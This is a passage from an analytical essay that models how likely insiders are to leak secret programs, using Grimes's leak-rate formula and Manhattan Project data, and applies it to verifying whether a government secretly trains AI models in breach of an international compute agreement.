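Including secrets that were kept improves the estimate of the leak rate, but the basic formula still assumes that the rate per person is the same for every program and never changes, that insiders decide independently whether to leak, and that everyone in the headcount knows the secret. The historical record fits none of these assumptions very well. Each can be replaced, and some replacements change the forecast a great deal.

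### Programs with different leak rates

The rates Grimes fitted range from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ for PRISM to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the FBI laboratory. Suppose half of all secret programs have the first rate and half the second, and outsiders cannot tell which rate a given program has. Consider a program of 20,000 person-years, such as 2,000 people for ten years.

A program of the tight kind has an expected 0.08 exposing leaks and a 7.9% chance of exposure, while one of the leaky kind has an expected 4.9 exposing leaks and a 99% chance. A program picked at random therefore has a 54% chance, halfway between the two. A forecaster who averages the two rates first gets 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, expects 2.5 exposing leaks, and arrives at 92%.

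Averaging the rates overstates exposure because it counts repeat leaks, when only the first leak in each program matters. Nearly all of those 2.5 expected leaks come from the leaky half of the programs, which would have 4.9 each. Averaging spreads the surplus over the tight programs, where a single leak would be enough for exposure. The chance of survival, exp(−NpT), is a convex function of p, meaning its graph sags below any straight line drawn between two of its points. Its average over several different rates is therefore always higher than its value at the average rate (Jensen's inequality).

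The replacement model therefore averages the survival probabilities rather than the rates. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with mean m and shape parameter k, the average chance of survival is (1 + mNT/k)^(−k). The more widely the rates vary, the smaller k is. For k = 1 and the same mean rate, the program of 20,000 person-years has a 71% chance of exposure.

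| Person-years | All programs tight | All programs leaky | Half of each kind | Every program at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 39% | 20% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 7.9% | 99% | 54% | 92% |
| 200,000 | 56% | over 99.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |

For small programs the mistake does no harm, because repeat leaks are rare and only the mean leak rate matters. Leaky programs account for 98% of that mean, so a forecast for a small, short program depends almost entirely on how common they are and how much they leak. At 50 person-years, using the lowest rate, as Grimes does, gives a chance of exposure one-thirtieth as large as allowing for both kinds of program.

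Variation among the people inside one program does not have this effect. If half the insiders in a single program had the low rate and half had the high one, 92% would be correct.

Variation between programs also changes what a long silence means. A program that has gone 20,000 person-years without exposure is 99% likely to be the tight kind. Its expected rate from then on is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per person, a twentieth of what an outsider should have assumed at the start. So in a mixed population the hazard falls with age, even though no individual program becomes safer.

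The evidence for two kinds of program is thin. It rests on the mismatch between the FBI laboratory and the other two cases, which a different headcount would remove. But a single rate shared by all programs is a stronger assumption.

### A hazard that starts low

Whitehurst and Buxtun both spent years complaining to their superiors before they went outside. Others may take even longer to decide they have a complaint. Martin and Mercer report that in most known cases of people betraying an employer's trust, the person became inclined to do so after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A secret program may therefore start with hardly anyone disposed to leak.

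In a simple two-step model, each of N insiders turns against the program at a rate a per year, and each of those who have turned goes outside at a rate b per year. After t years about Nat people have turned, so the hazard of the whole program is about Nabt, which is zero at the start and grows in proportion to time.

The resulting distribution is a Weibull distribution with shape 2. Under a Weibull distribution, the chance of survival to time t is exp(−(t/θ)^k), where θ sets the timescale and k is the shape. The hazard is constant when k = 1, which gives the exponential distribution, and rises linearly with time when k = 2.

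The table compares the two, with θ chosen so that half of all programs come out within six years, the time Grimes assigned to PRISM and the FBI case.

| Time since the start | Chance of exposure, constant hazard | Chance of exposure, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 years | 29% | 16% |
| 6 years | 50% | 50% |
| 12 years | 75% | 94% |

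The two models agree at six years and differ most at the beginning. For short periods, the ratio between their estimates is roughly six divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 12 at six months and 72 at one month. Knowing only that half of all programs last six years is not enough to choose between the models, and a dozen exposure dates clustered around six years would hardly help. Choosing between them would require examples of programs exposed in their first months, or a long list of programs that got through those months without exposure.

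The delay can matter even when insiders turn quickly. Suppose a program has 100 insiders, each with a 2% chance per year of turning against it, and those who turn spend an average of two years trying to change things from inside. The chance of exposure within six months is 11%, compared with 63% if they went straight to outsiders. Within two years, the chances are 77% and 98%.

Some insiders are ready to leak soon after they join. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, visited the Communist Party's New York office in October 1944, less than a year after he started work there. According to the Nuclear Museum, he eventually passed a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb. A more realistic hazard would have a constant part for people like Hall and a rising part for everyone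 else. Even a small constant part dominates early on. If it is a tenth of the constant hazard in the table, it raises the six-month figure for the rising model from 0.5% to just over 1%.

Grimes's 2016 equation for a changing leak rate contains the same error as his treatment of changing headcounts. When the rate rises linearly, the error doubles the accumulated hazard, so a program with a true 50% chance of exposure appears to have a 75% chance.

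Delay makes the hazard rise with age, and variation between programs makes it fall. If the two effects happened to cancel, a large set of programs could show a roughly constant hazard, but we could infer very little from that about the first six months of any one program.

### Insiders who move together

The same news often reaches all the insiders, so their decisions to leak aren't independent. Leaks then come in clusters, and every leak after the first in a cluster is redundant.

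In the earlier example, 100 insiders produce an expected 0.5 exposing leaks over five years, which gives a 39% chance of exposure. If leaks always came in groups of five, with the same expected total, the expected number of groups would be 0.1 and the chance of exposure would be 9.5%.

Reliability engineers deal with this by adding a common cause, an event that affects all the parts of a system at once. In a secret program it could be a scandal, a purge, or a change of government. Suppose each insider exposes the program at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year in quiet times, scandals occur at a rate of 10% a year, and each insider has a 1% chance of exposing the program when one occurs. With 100 insiders, at least one exposes it in 63% of scandals. The average rate per person over time is 1.1 in 1,000 a year, and the table shows the results over five years.

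| Insiders | Chance of exposure, with scandals | Chance of exposure, same average rate, independent insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 42% |
| 200 | 41% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.6% |

A thousand insiders acting independently are almost certain to give the secret away. In the scandal model, much depends on whether a scandal happens, and when one does, adding people beyond a few hundred makes little difference. The timing of exposure in this model also depends on events unrelated to the program's age or size.

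The Manhattan Project relied on a motive that nearly everyone in it shared. Its official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists page *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, says the grounds for protecting information were "largely patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the advantage of surprise over the enemy. Such loyalty lowers everyone's leak rate at the same time, and it would presumably have weakened in many people at once if the government had turned the project to a purpose they disliked. Fear can work the same way. Project security reminded employees who broke the rules that the Espionage Act might apply to them.

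Neither Grimes's remark about panic after a purge nor the wartime example gives a figure for how strongly insiders' decisions are correlated, so the 10% and 1% above are only illustrations. It is clearer that, for a given average rate, clustered leaks make exposure less likely than the basic formula gives.

### Workers who know only part

A compartmented program tells each worker only what the job requires. The historian Shapin writes in *Loose Talk* that the army made this an organisational imperative in the Manhattan Project. Thousands of lower-level workers knew nothing about the intended product, and the rule also restricted what many of the elite scientists knew about the bomb's design and the making of its fuel. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only the project's officials and top scientists knew its true nature. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium plants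 in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on, and the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

In such a program, Np becomes a sum over groups, with each group's headcount multiplied by its own rate. Suppose a program employs 2,000 people, of whom 40 know its purpose and have a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year. The other 1,960 know only that something odd is going on, and their rate is 1 in 100,000 because they have less to tell. The 40 contribute a hazard of 0.04 per year and the rest contribute 0.02, so the chance of exposure over five years is 26%. Counting only the 40 would give 18%, and counting all 2,000 at the higher rate would make exposure practically certain. The larger group accounts for a third of the hazard, despite a rate a hundred times lower, because it has so many people.

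*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models why a secret organisation would let information spread. Members of a criminal organisation each hold incriminating information about themselves. Ann can give hers to Bob, who can then punish her if she stops cooperating. This makes the organisation work better, but if the police catch Bob, they get Ann as well.

They illustrate it with four members. The organisation gains 1 from connecting a member to somebody who can hold him to his word, and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police catch A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with a higher probability, β. Sharing A's information with B brings an expected loss of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, because it does harm only when the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. This is less than the gain of 1, so A and B should be linked. C could then share his information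 with D, for an expected loss of 2β(1 − β), or with the A–B pair, for an expected loss of 7/8 × (1 − β), since the police catch at least one of that pair with probability 7/16.

If β is 0.3, linking C to D raises the expected loss by 0.42 and linking C to the A–B pair raises it by 0.61, so the best structure is two separate pairs. If β is 0.6, the increases are 0.48 and 0.35, so A and B should become a hub that holds everyone's information. The best structure changes at β = 7/16. In general, when the police are about equally likely to catch any member, the organisation does best with isolated pairs or no sharing at all. When the risks are very unequal, it does best with a hub of the one or two members who are hardest to catch.

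A group's structure determines how much a single defector can give away. Suppose 100 people work in 50 isolated pairs for a total of 500 person-years, and the leak rate is 1 in 1,000 per person-year. There is a 39% chance that at least one pair is exposed, but on average only 1% of members are in an exposed pair. Police who want to dismantle a gang care about the 1%, while a government that wants to know whether a rival is breaking an agreement cares about the 39%, provided that each pair knows what the program is for.

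Baccara and Bar-Isaac model criminals, who can't enforce their agreements in court and so need a hold over one another. Their model covers detection by the police but not members who volunteer information. A government can imprison staff who break the rules, so it has less need to let them know one another's secrets and can probably compartmentalize its programs more tightly than a gang could.

Keeping the contents of a program from most of its staff doesn't hide its existence from them. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, says that most work in an AI laboratory would not need direct access to the full weights of the most advanced model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Restricting access to the weights helps against theft, but an engineer who never touches them may still know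 that a large model is in training.

### Fifteen hundred leaks from the Manhattan Project

If each leak independently has a chance q of leading to exposure, the per-person rate p equals rq, where r is the rate at which an insider leaks anything at all. Exposed programs let us estimate only this product. The Manhattan Project provides rare evidence about r because its security staff investigated leaks while the project was still secret.

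The official history says that they investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leakage from September 1943 on, and took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. FAS judges that most of the leaks were inadvertent. The history also lists about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. (The *New York Times* report that Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reproduces in part calls the espionage cases "confirmed", but the history itself says "suspected".)

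Calculating a leak rate per person requires a headcount. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944, citing a postwar personnel report. AI Frontiers gives nearly 129,000. If 129,000 people had worked on the project for three years, 1,500 leaks over those 387,000 person-years would be 3.9 × 10⁻³ per person per year, or one for every 258 person-years.

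This rate is about 950 times the one Grimes used for his forecasts and 16 times his highest. If each of those leaks had exposed the project, it would have stayed secret for 17 hours on average.

The estimate is rough. Its three-year period is too long, since the count starts in September 1943 and the *Times* report dates the security history to December 1945. Using the peak workforce over those 28 months gives 5.1 × 10⁻³, which is still too low because employment was below its peak for most of the period. Turnover, on its own, would make the estimate too high, because workers who left took what they knew with them. Wellerstein estimates that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month and that around 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, which gives about three leaks for every thousand people hired.

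The numerator is just as uncertain. The 1,500 are investigations, and some of them led to people with no connection to the project. io9's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* retells several:

- At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when "we would use the atomic bomb". He had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and worked out the rest from magazines and gossip.
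- An engineer left a highly secret file at Penn Station in New York while he telephoned his wife. A security agent found it at the information booth, and the firm dismissed the engineer.
- A confidential secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that "the product" would end the war quickly, then dropped the letter on a bus. She lost her job too.
- A patent engineer read about the power of uranium-235 in a religious pamphlet and asked his firm to look into it. Preachers had been drawing on the same pamphlet for their sermons.

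Only the engineer and the secretary were insiders, which could make the estimate too high. But the security staff can't have heard about every careless remark, so the true rate of insider leaks could be higher or lower than the estimate.

Hardly any of this reached the public. When President Truman announced the project on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, Americans were astounded to learn of an operation comparable in size to their automobile industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The project went 387,000 person-years without public exposure, so the rate for that kind of exposure was probably below 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year. At that rate, the project would have had only a 5% chance of keeping its secret. Grimes's rate is below this limit and would have given the project about a one in five chance.

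The project was less secret from the public than the announcement made it seem. In March 1944 the columnist John Raper, who had come across Los Alamos on holiday, described it in the *Cleveland Press* under the headline "Forbidden City". Wellerstein, quoted by the History News Network, says the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington before the bomb fell.

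The Soviet government knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Hall all passed it information from Los Alamos, and the investigators who were chasing loose talk did not suspect them, as *AHF*, an Atomic Heritage Foundation news item in the Los Alamos Daily Post, points out. In *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) describes how officials wrongly claimed in the official history that quick action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. He supplied information on the bomb's design from 1944 to 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), which adds that Stalin is said to have known of the project long before Truman did. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman wrote on the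 back of a photograph that Stalin did not know about the bomb, a claim that the Department of Energy labels incorrect.

Counting George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, that makes at least five spies. The others all worked at Los Alamos, which by Wellerstein's account had at most a couple of thousand staff, or about 5,000 person-years over two and a half years.

| What counts as a leak | Number | Person-years | Rate per person-year |
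|---|---|---|---|
| Leak cases, 129,000 people for three years | 1,500 | 387,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Leak cases, peak workforce for 28 months | 1,500 | 292,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Known Soviet spies, whole workforce | 5 | 387,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Known Soviet spies, Los Alamos only | 4 | 5,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exposure to the American public | 0 | 387,000 | below 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Grimes's rate for his forecasts | – | – | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |

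The two rows for spies differ by a factor of about sixty, roughly the effect of counting only people close to the secret. Both figures are minimums, since Seborer went unidentified for more than seventy years and there may be other spies who are still unidentified.

One pair of values for r and q can't describe both careless talk and espionage. The careless leaks were common and almost never mattered. The spies' leaks were rare, went straight to a government that wanted them, and were missing from the list of cases. Multiplying the 1,500 cases by a small chance of exposure to estimate p would therefore leave out the leaks that did the damage. A better model would give each kind of leak its own rate and add the hazards. It would also use a separate q for each audience, since a leak that meant nothing to a churchgoer might have meant a good deal to a physicist in Moscow.

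General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that harmless leaks could add up. A passage from his memoirs, reposted as Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, describes several security breaks, including a radio talk about atomic explosions that drew on a scientist outside the project. As far as his staff could discover, none had attracted particular interest, but this is weak reassurance because they had also missed the spies. Censorship helped to make the information harder to piece together. In 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements.

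If outsiders need several fragments before they believe a program exists, exposure might come with the third leak instead of the first. When the expected number of leaked fragments is 0.5, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, but the chance of three or more is 1.4%. When it is three, the chances are 95% and 58%, and when it is ten, both are above 99%. Such a program is very safe at first and then exposed quickly, as in the two-step model of the reluctant whistleblower. The number of fragments needed depends on who is collecting them, and a foreign intelligence service that already suspects something may need only one.

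## What the fitted rates predict for a training run of several months

A six-month training run is short compared with the secrets discussed so far. PRISM lasted about six years and the Tuskegee study forty. When T is half a year, the chance that insiders expose the run is 1 − exp(−0.5Np).

The calculations below use 300, 1,000 and 5,000 insiders. The first figure fits the hundreds of people whom Baker and colleagues associate with large-scale AI development. The other two illustrate projects in which the people who buy the chips and who build and guard the site also know the secret.

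Of the three programs Grimes studied, PRISM has the lowest leak rate and the FBI laboratory the highest. Both are rates per employee, and they probably underestimate leaks when applied to insiders. The table therefore adds two rates for people closer to a secret, one based on the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos and one that counts only the 28 hair analysts in the FBI case.

| Leak rate per person-year | 300 insiders | 1,000 insiders | 5,000 insiders |
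|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (PRISM, all NSA staff) | 0.06% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (FBI laboratory, all forensic staff) | 3.6% | 11.5% | 46% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ (Soviet spies at Los Alamos) | 11% | 33% | 86% |
| 4.4 × 10⁻³ (FBI laboratory, hair analysts only) | 48% | 89% | over 99.9% |

At every rate in the range Grimes published, the run would more likely than not stay secret, even with 5,000 insiders. At his highest rate, that many insiders would give a 46% chance of exposure, or 30% under his yearly formula, which caps the hazard. An even chance of exposure would take about 5,700 insiders at his highest rate and about 339,000 at his lowest, which is more than two and a half times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project.

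The two lower rows predict a much higher chance of a leak, but one rate comes from a single exposure and the other from four spies at one laboratory. For a project of 300 people, the forecast ranges from 0.06% to 48%, depending on which row applies.

### Counting person-years instead of months

Training is only one stage of a covert run. Before it starts, the violating government has to obtain chips without the other parties noticing, find a site with enough power, and recruit staff. Afterwards, it has to hide the model until it has gained the advantage it wanted. People who finish their part and leave still know the secret, so the number of insiders grows from stage to stage.

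Here is an invented project with 1,000 insiders at its peak.

| Stage | Months | Insiders | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and obtaining chips | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Building the site and recruiting | 6 | 400 | 200 |
| Training | 6 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hiding the finished model | 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The whole project takes 1,800 person-years, compared with 500 for the training alone. At Grimes's highest rate, the chance of exposure is 36%, about three times the 11.5% in the first table. At his lowest rate, it is 0.7%.

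The training itself may take far less than six months, depending on the rule and the number of chips. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare in *How to Catch a GPU* limit the total number of operations in a training run, and their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a unit of computing power, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an average of 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days and the 10²⁵ limit in a month. They would need eight years to pass 10²⁷, but 100,000 could do it in under ten months.

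A three-day run adds only about eight person-years to a project with 1,000 insiders, so nearly all the risk comes from the months before and after. A forecast based on the length of the run would omit that risk.

### Leaks that come too late

A leak helps the other parties only if they can still act on it. They have to check the report, agree on a response, and then get the project stopped, perhaps through an inspection that the violator tries to delay. The usable window closes that much earlier than the event they want to prevent. If D is the time of that event and r the time they need to respond, the chance of a timely exposure is

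1 − exp(−p × person-years before D − r).

In the hypothetical project, training ends after 24 months. If the parties need three months to respond, only leaks in the first 21 months come early enough for them to stop the model from being finished. Those months contain 550 person-years.

| Event to prevent | Months needed to respond | Usable window | Person-years | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
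| End of training | 9 | 15 months | 200 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| End of training | 6 | 18 months | 300 | 0.12% | 7.1% |
| End of training | 3 | 21 months | 550 | 0.22% | 12.6% |
| Use of the model a year later | 3 | 33 months | 1,550 | 0.63% | 32% |

Cutting the response time from nine months to three makes the window 40% longer but multiplies the person-years by 2.75, because most insiders join late. If the response is slow, a large share of the leaks therefore come too late to act on. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, so their survey gives no value for r.

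A violator can shorten the window by telling people later. In *Timely exposure of a secret project*, Hermans, Hamers and colleagues model a defender who wants to detect a hostile project early and an attacker who schedules its activities to stay undiscovered as long as possible. They find that a late-start schedule, in which each activity begins as late as the deadline allows, is a dominant strategy for the attacker, meaning it is at least as good as any other schedule whatever the defender does.

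The hypothetical project recruits in stages. If it had instead brought in all 1,000 people when construction began, it would have added 300 person-years to the window, and the chance of a timely exposure at the highest rate (with a three-month response) would have risen from 12.6% to 19%. The leak formula omits a drawback of late starts, which is that a project with no slack in its schedule overruns as soon as a chip shipment is late.

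The window is much longer if the parties care more about what the violator does with the finished model than about the model itself. In *AI 2040*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. They present their scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

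Scott Alexander, a contributor to Plan A, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team assumes China might hide 1.5% of its computing power from the deal. The team calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that their owner gains a decisive advantage.

Over ten years, a thousand insiders would accumulate 10,000 person-years, and the chance of exposure would be 4% at Grimes's lowest rate and 91% at his highest. The ten-year window assumes that the hidden project is as slow as the AI Futures Project expects. Under that group's *Plan A*, all AI research is public, so a covert project could read it and would be held back by a shortage of chips rather than ideas.

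### When AI does more of the research

If AI systems did more AI development, fewer people would need to know about a covert run. At the highest fitted rate, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 750 would lower the chance of exposure over a six-month run from 11.5% to 8.8%. Cutting it to 100 would lower the chance to 1.2%.

But better AI doesn't have to mean fewer people. A laboratory whose AI does more may keep everyone and attempt more research.

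Research is also only part of a covert project. If 300 of the 1,000 insiders are researchers and AI replaces nine-tenths of them, 730 insiders remain, because the AI doesn't replace the people who smuggle chips or guard buildings. AI could still lower the person-years by shortening the project. Halving both the staff and the time would cut the person-years to a quarter.

All these reductions are small compared with the uncertainty about p. Replacing the highest fitted rate with the lowest has the same effect as cutting the staff from 1,000 to 17.

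Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warn that AI models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. Their model subtracts an index of the detectors' ability to observe from an index of the violator's ability to evade detection. The evasion index starts at 20 and the observation index at 50, so the detectors begin 30 points ahead.

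Evasion then improves along an S-shaped curve, driven by commercial AI, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detectors currently lead, and they offer the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They also cite a more optimistic view, that states may struggle to absorb new technology into weapons programs, but they answer that general-purpose AI is so widely available that most states probably already have people who can use it.

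The difference in timing also applies to covert training. The number of staff could shrink a little with each new model, while governments may not strengthen whistleblower channels until a violation embarrasses them.

### What silence proves

A government that has heard nothing from inside a rival's AI projects may take this as evidence that the rival is complying. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let π be the probability that the government assigned to a covert run beforehand and q the chance that such a run would have come out by now. After hearing nothing, the probability of a run is

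π(1 − q) / (1 − πq).

The numerator is the probability that a run exists and has not leaked. The denominator is the probability of hearing nothing, whether or not a run exists. With a prior of 10% and q at 11.5%, the fraction is 0.0885 / 0.9885, or 8.95%.

| Chance that a run would have come out | A case that gives this chance | Belief in a run after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000 insiders, six months, lowest rate | 9.98% |
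| 11.5% | 1,000 insiders, six months, highest rate | 8.95% |
| 90% | 1,000 insiders, nine years and five months, highest rate | 1.1% |

Six months without a leak is therefore almost worthless as evidence that there is no covert run. For that silence to halve the government's suspicion from 10% to 5%, a covert run would need about a 53% chance of leaking in that time. At the highest fitted rate, that takes 3,050 person-years, or 6,100 insiders for six months.

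Grimes could draw strong conclusions from the absence of a leak about a moon hoax because he estimated that hundreds of thousands of people would have known about it for decades. No plausible training run would involve nearly that many people for nearly that long.

Silence is also less informative when the government doesn't know the leak rate. If it gives equal weight to Grimes's lowest and highest rates and starts with a 10% suspicion that a run with 1,000 insiders exists, ten years of silence lower that suspicion to 5.5%. Ten more years lower it only to 4.9%, because a run that had stayed secret for so long would almost certainly have the lower leak rate.

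A credible report changes a government's belief much more than silence does. If convincing but false reports, perhaps forged by a third country, appear 1% of the time whether or not there is a run, then a report raises the government's belief in a run from 10% to 58% when q is 11.5%. When q is 0.2%, it raises that belief only to about 12%, because the report is far more likely to be false. A government therefore needs more corroboration before acting on a report if it expects fewer leaks from real programs.

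### Satellites, power use and chip records

Outsiders can also find a covert run without help from insiders. If they do so at a constant rate d, the run's total hazard is Np + d, and the chance of exposure by either route is 1 − exp(−(Np + d)T).

A constant d describes satellite searches poorly, though, because when a satellite photographs the same ordinary-looking building every week, the later pictures add little information. Discovery by satellite is closer to a single test that a site passes or fails according to its size. If s is the chance that the site fails, the run stays secret with probability (1 − s) exp(−NpT).

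In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how this chance depends on size. A data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

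A site with a tenth of the chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-meter container. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and none below.

Electricity records help less. A utility company can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters have similar loads. Someone would also have to persuade the suspect government to share the records.

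Chip records are more promising. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more that nobody is trying to hide, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The figure for unhidden sites rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

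How these estimates matter depends on the compute limit an agreement sets. Under the earlier assumptions, a six-month run needs about 160 H100 chips to pass the 10²⁴ limit, 1,600 for 10²⁵ and 160,000 for 10²⁷. The smallest cluster is hardly bigger than the container and far smaller than anything Clymer's program could find. The largest would draw some 160 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider even a 100,000-chip site difficult to conceal.

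Human sources add most to the chance of exposure when satellites are unlikely to detect the run. For 1,000 insiders over six months, if satellites have a 95% chance of detecting the run, the total chance of exposure is 95.0% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 95.6% at his highest. If satellites have a 5% chance, the totals are 5.2% and 16%.

But small sites also tend to have few insiders. A run on 160 chips might involve 30 people, and even at the highest fitted rate, the chance that any of them exposes it within six months is below 0.4%. An agreement with a very low limit could therefore lose both kinds of detection.

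A violator could split 160,000 chips among more than sixteen sites, each under 10 megawatts, but exchanging data between the sites would slow training somewhat. Splitting could also make a leak more likely. If each of sixteen sites needed 20 extra insiders, the project would grow from 1,000 to 1,320 people, and the chance of a leak over six months at the highest fitted rate would rise from 11.5% to 15%.

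The formula also treats the two routes as independent, although each can help the other. An anonymous letter that nobody would have believed becomes convincing if a satellite image shows unexplained chillers at the address it gives.

*Plan A* is more confident than Koopmanschap and Barten. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they sit in data centers too big to hide and the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. They also report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

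If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000, nearly twice as many as a six-month run needs to exceed even the loosest limit. The estimates differ partly because *Plan A* assumes that both governments let inspectors into chip factories and data centers, while the figure of a million unaccounted chips starts from public information. *Plan A* bases its confidence on both the chance of finding the hidden project and the project's expected slowness.

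*Plan A* explains how it would trace the chips in a supplement on covert AI projects. The estimates quoted from it cover chips and the speed of progress but don't include a leak rate per insider, so we can't use them to choose a row of the first table.

### What a wrong leak rate costs each side

Overestimating p harms a verifier more than underestimating it. Suppose a government believes a rival's covert run would have had a 90% chance of leaking when the true chance was 0.2%. After a period of silence, it puts the probability of a run at 1.1% instead of 9.98%, and it may cut back on satellites and inspections because it relies on insiders to reveal a run. If it underestimates p, it pays for monitoring it didn't need or turns down an agreement that would have worked.

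The dangerous error for a violator is to underestimate p, because it may then start a project that its own people expose. A violator that overestimates p gives up a run that would probably have stayed secret, which benefits everyone else.

A cautious verifier would therefore assume the lowest plausible leak rate, and a cautious violator the highest. Grimes used his lowest rate to be generous to conspirators, so it is a sensible starting point for an inspectorate, but a government planning to cheat would be reckless to start from it.

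Leaks can deter cheating more effectively than they can stop it, because exposure at any time may harm the violator, while the verifier benefits only from exposure that leaves time to respond. At the highest rate, the violator in the invented project faces a 36% chance of exposure over the full 1,800 person-years. A verifier that needs three months to respond has only a 12.6% chance of learning about the project in time to prevent the end of training.

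How much risk a violator accepts depends on the stakes. If exposure would hurt the violator ten times as much as success would help, the run is worth attempting only when the chance of exposure is below 1 in 11 (9.1%). Over six months, that allows about 780 insiders at the highest fitted leak rate and about 46,600 at the lowest. A government that believes the highest rate might be deterred or might cut its staff, while one that believes the lowest would hardly think about leaks.

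In the branch of its scenario where China attempts a covert project, the AI Futures Project judges that the project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, which is too low to make the attempt worthwhile. That figure doesn't show how likely the group thinks exposure is. A 95% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of moving fast enough would give just under 10%, but so would a 10% chance of staying hidden and a 95% chance of moving fast enough.

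A reader who quoted the estimate in a comment on the group's blog objected that winning may not be the only aim. Signing the deal slows the United States, so China might gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project never succeeded. On that view, a low chance of success doesn't deter cheating, and deterrence depends on the penalty if insiders talk and how likely the violator thinks that is.

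## Would people in a covert AI project leak at the same rate?

Grimes's leak rates come from secrets kept by staff at American agencies, and those secrets were of a different kind than a government's training of a forbidden AI model. The table lists the main differences and their likely effect on the per-person leak rate p.

| | PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI laboratory | A covert training run | Effect on p |
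|---|---|---|---|
| How people came to know | The men who talked came across the secret at work | The project picks and vets its recruits, though builders and suppliers know something too | Lowers it |
| Penalty for talking | From none (Buxtun) to a lost job (Whitehurst) and criminal charges (Snowden) | Prison, possibly execution | Lowers it |
| Legality | Disputed, or nobody asked | Breach of a signed agreement | Raises it |
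| What one person can prove | Little without documents | The address of a building full of undeclared chips | Raises it |
| Who wants the report | Journalists, and superiors who mostly ignored it | Rival governments and perhaps an inspectorate | Raises it |

Nobody has measured these effects in a secret state project. The evidence comes from whistleblowers in ordinary organisations, from cartels, and from recent leaks at AI companies.

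### Thirty people who spoke

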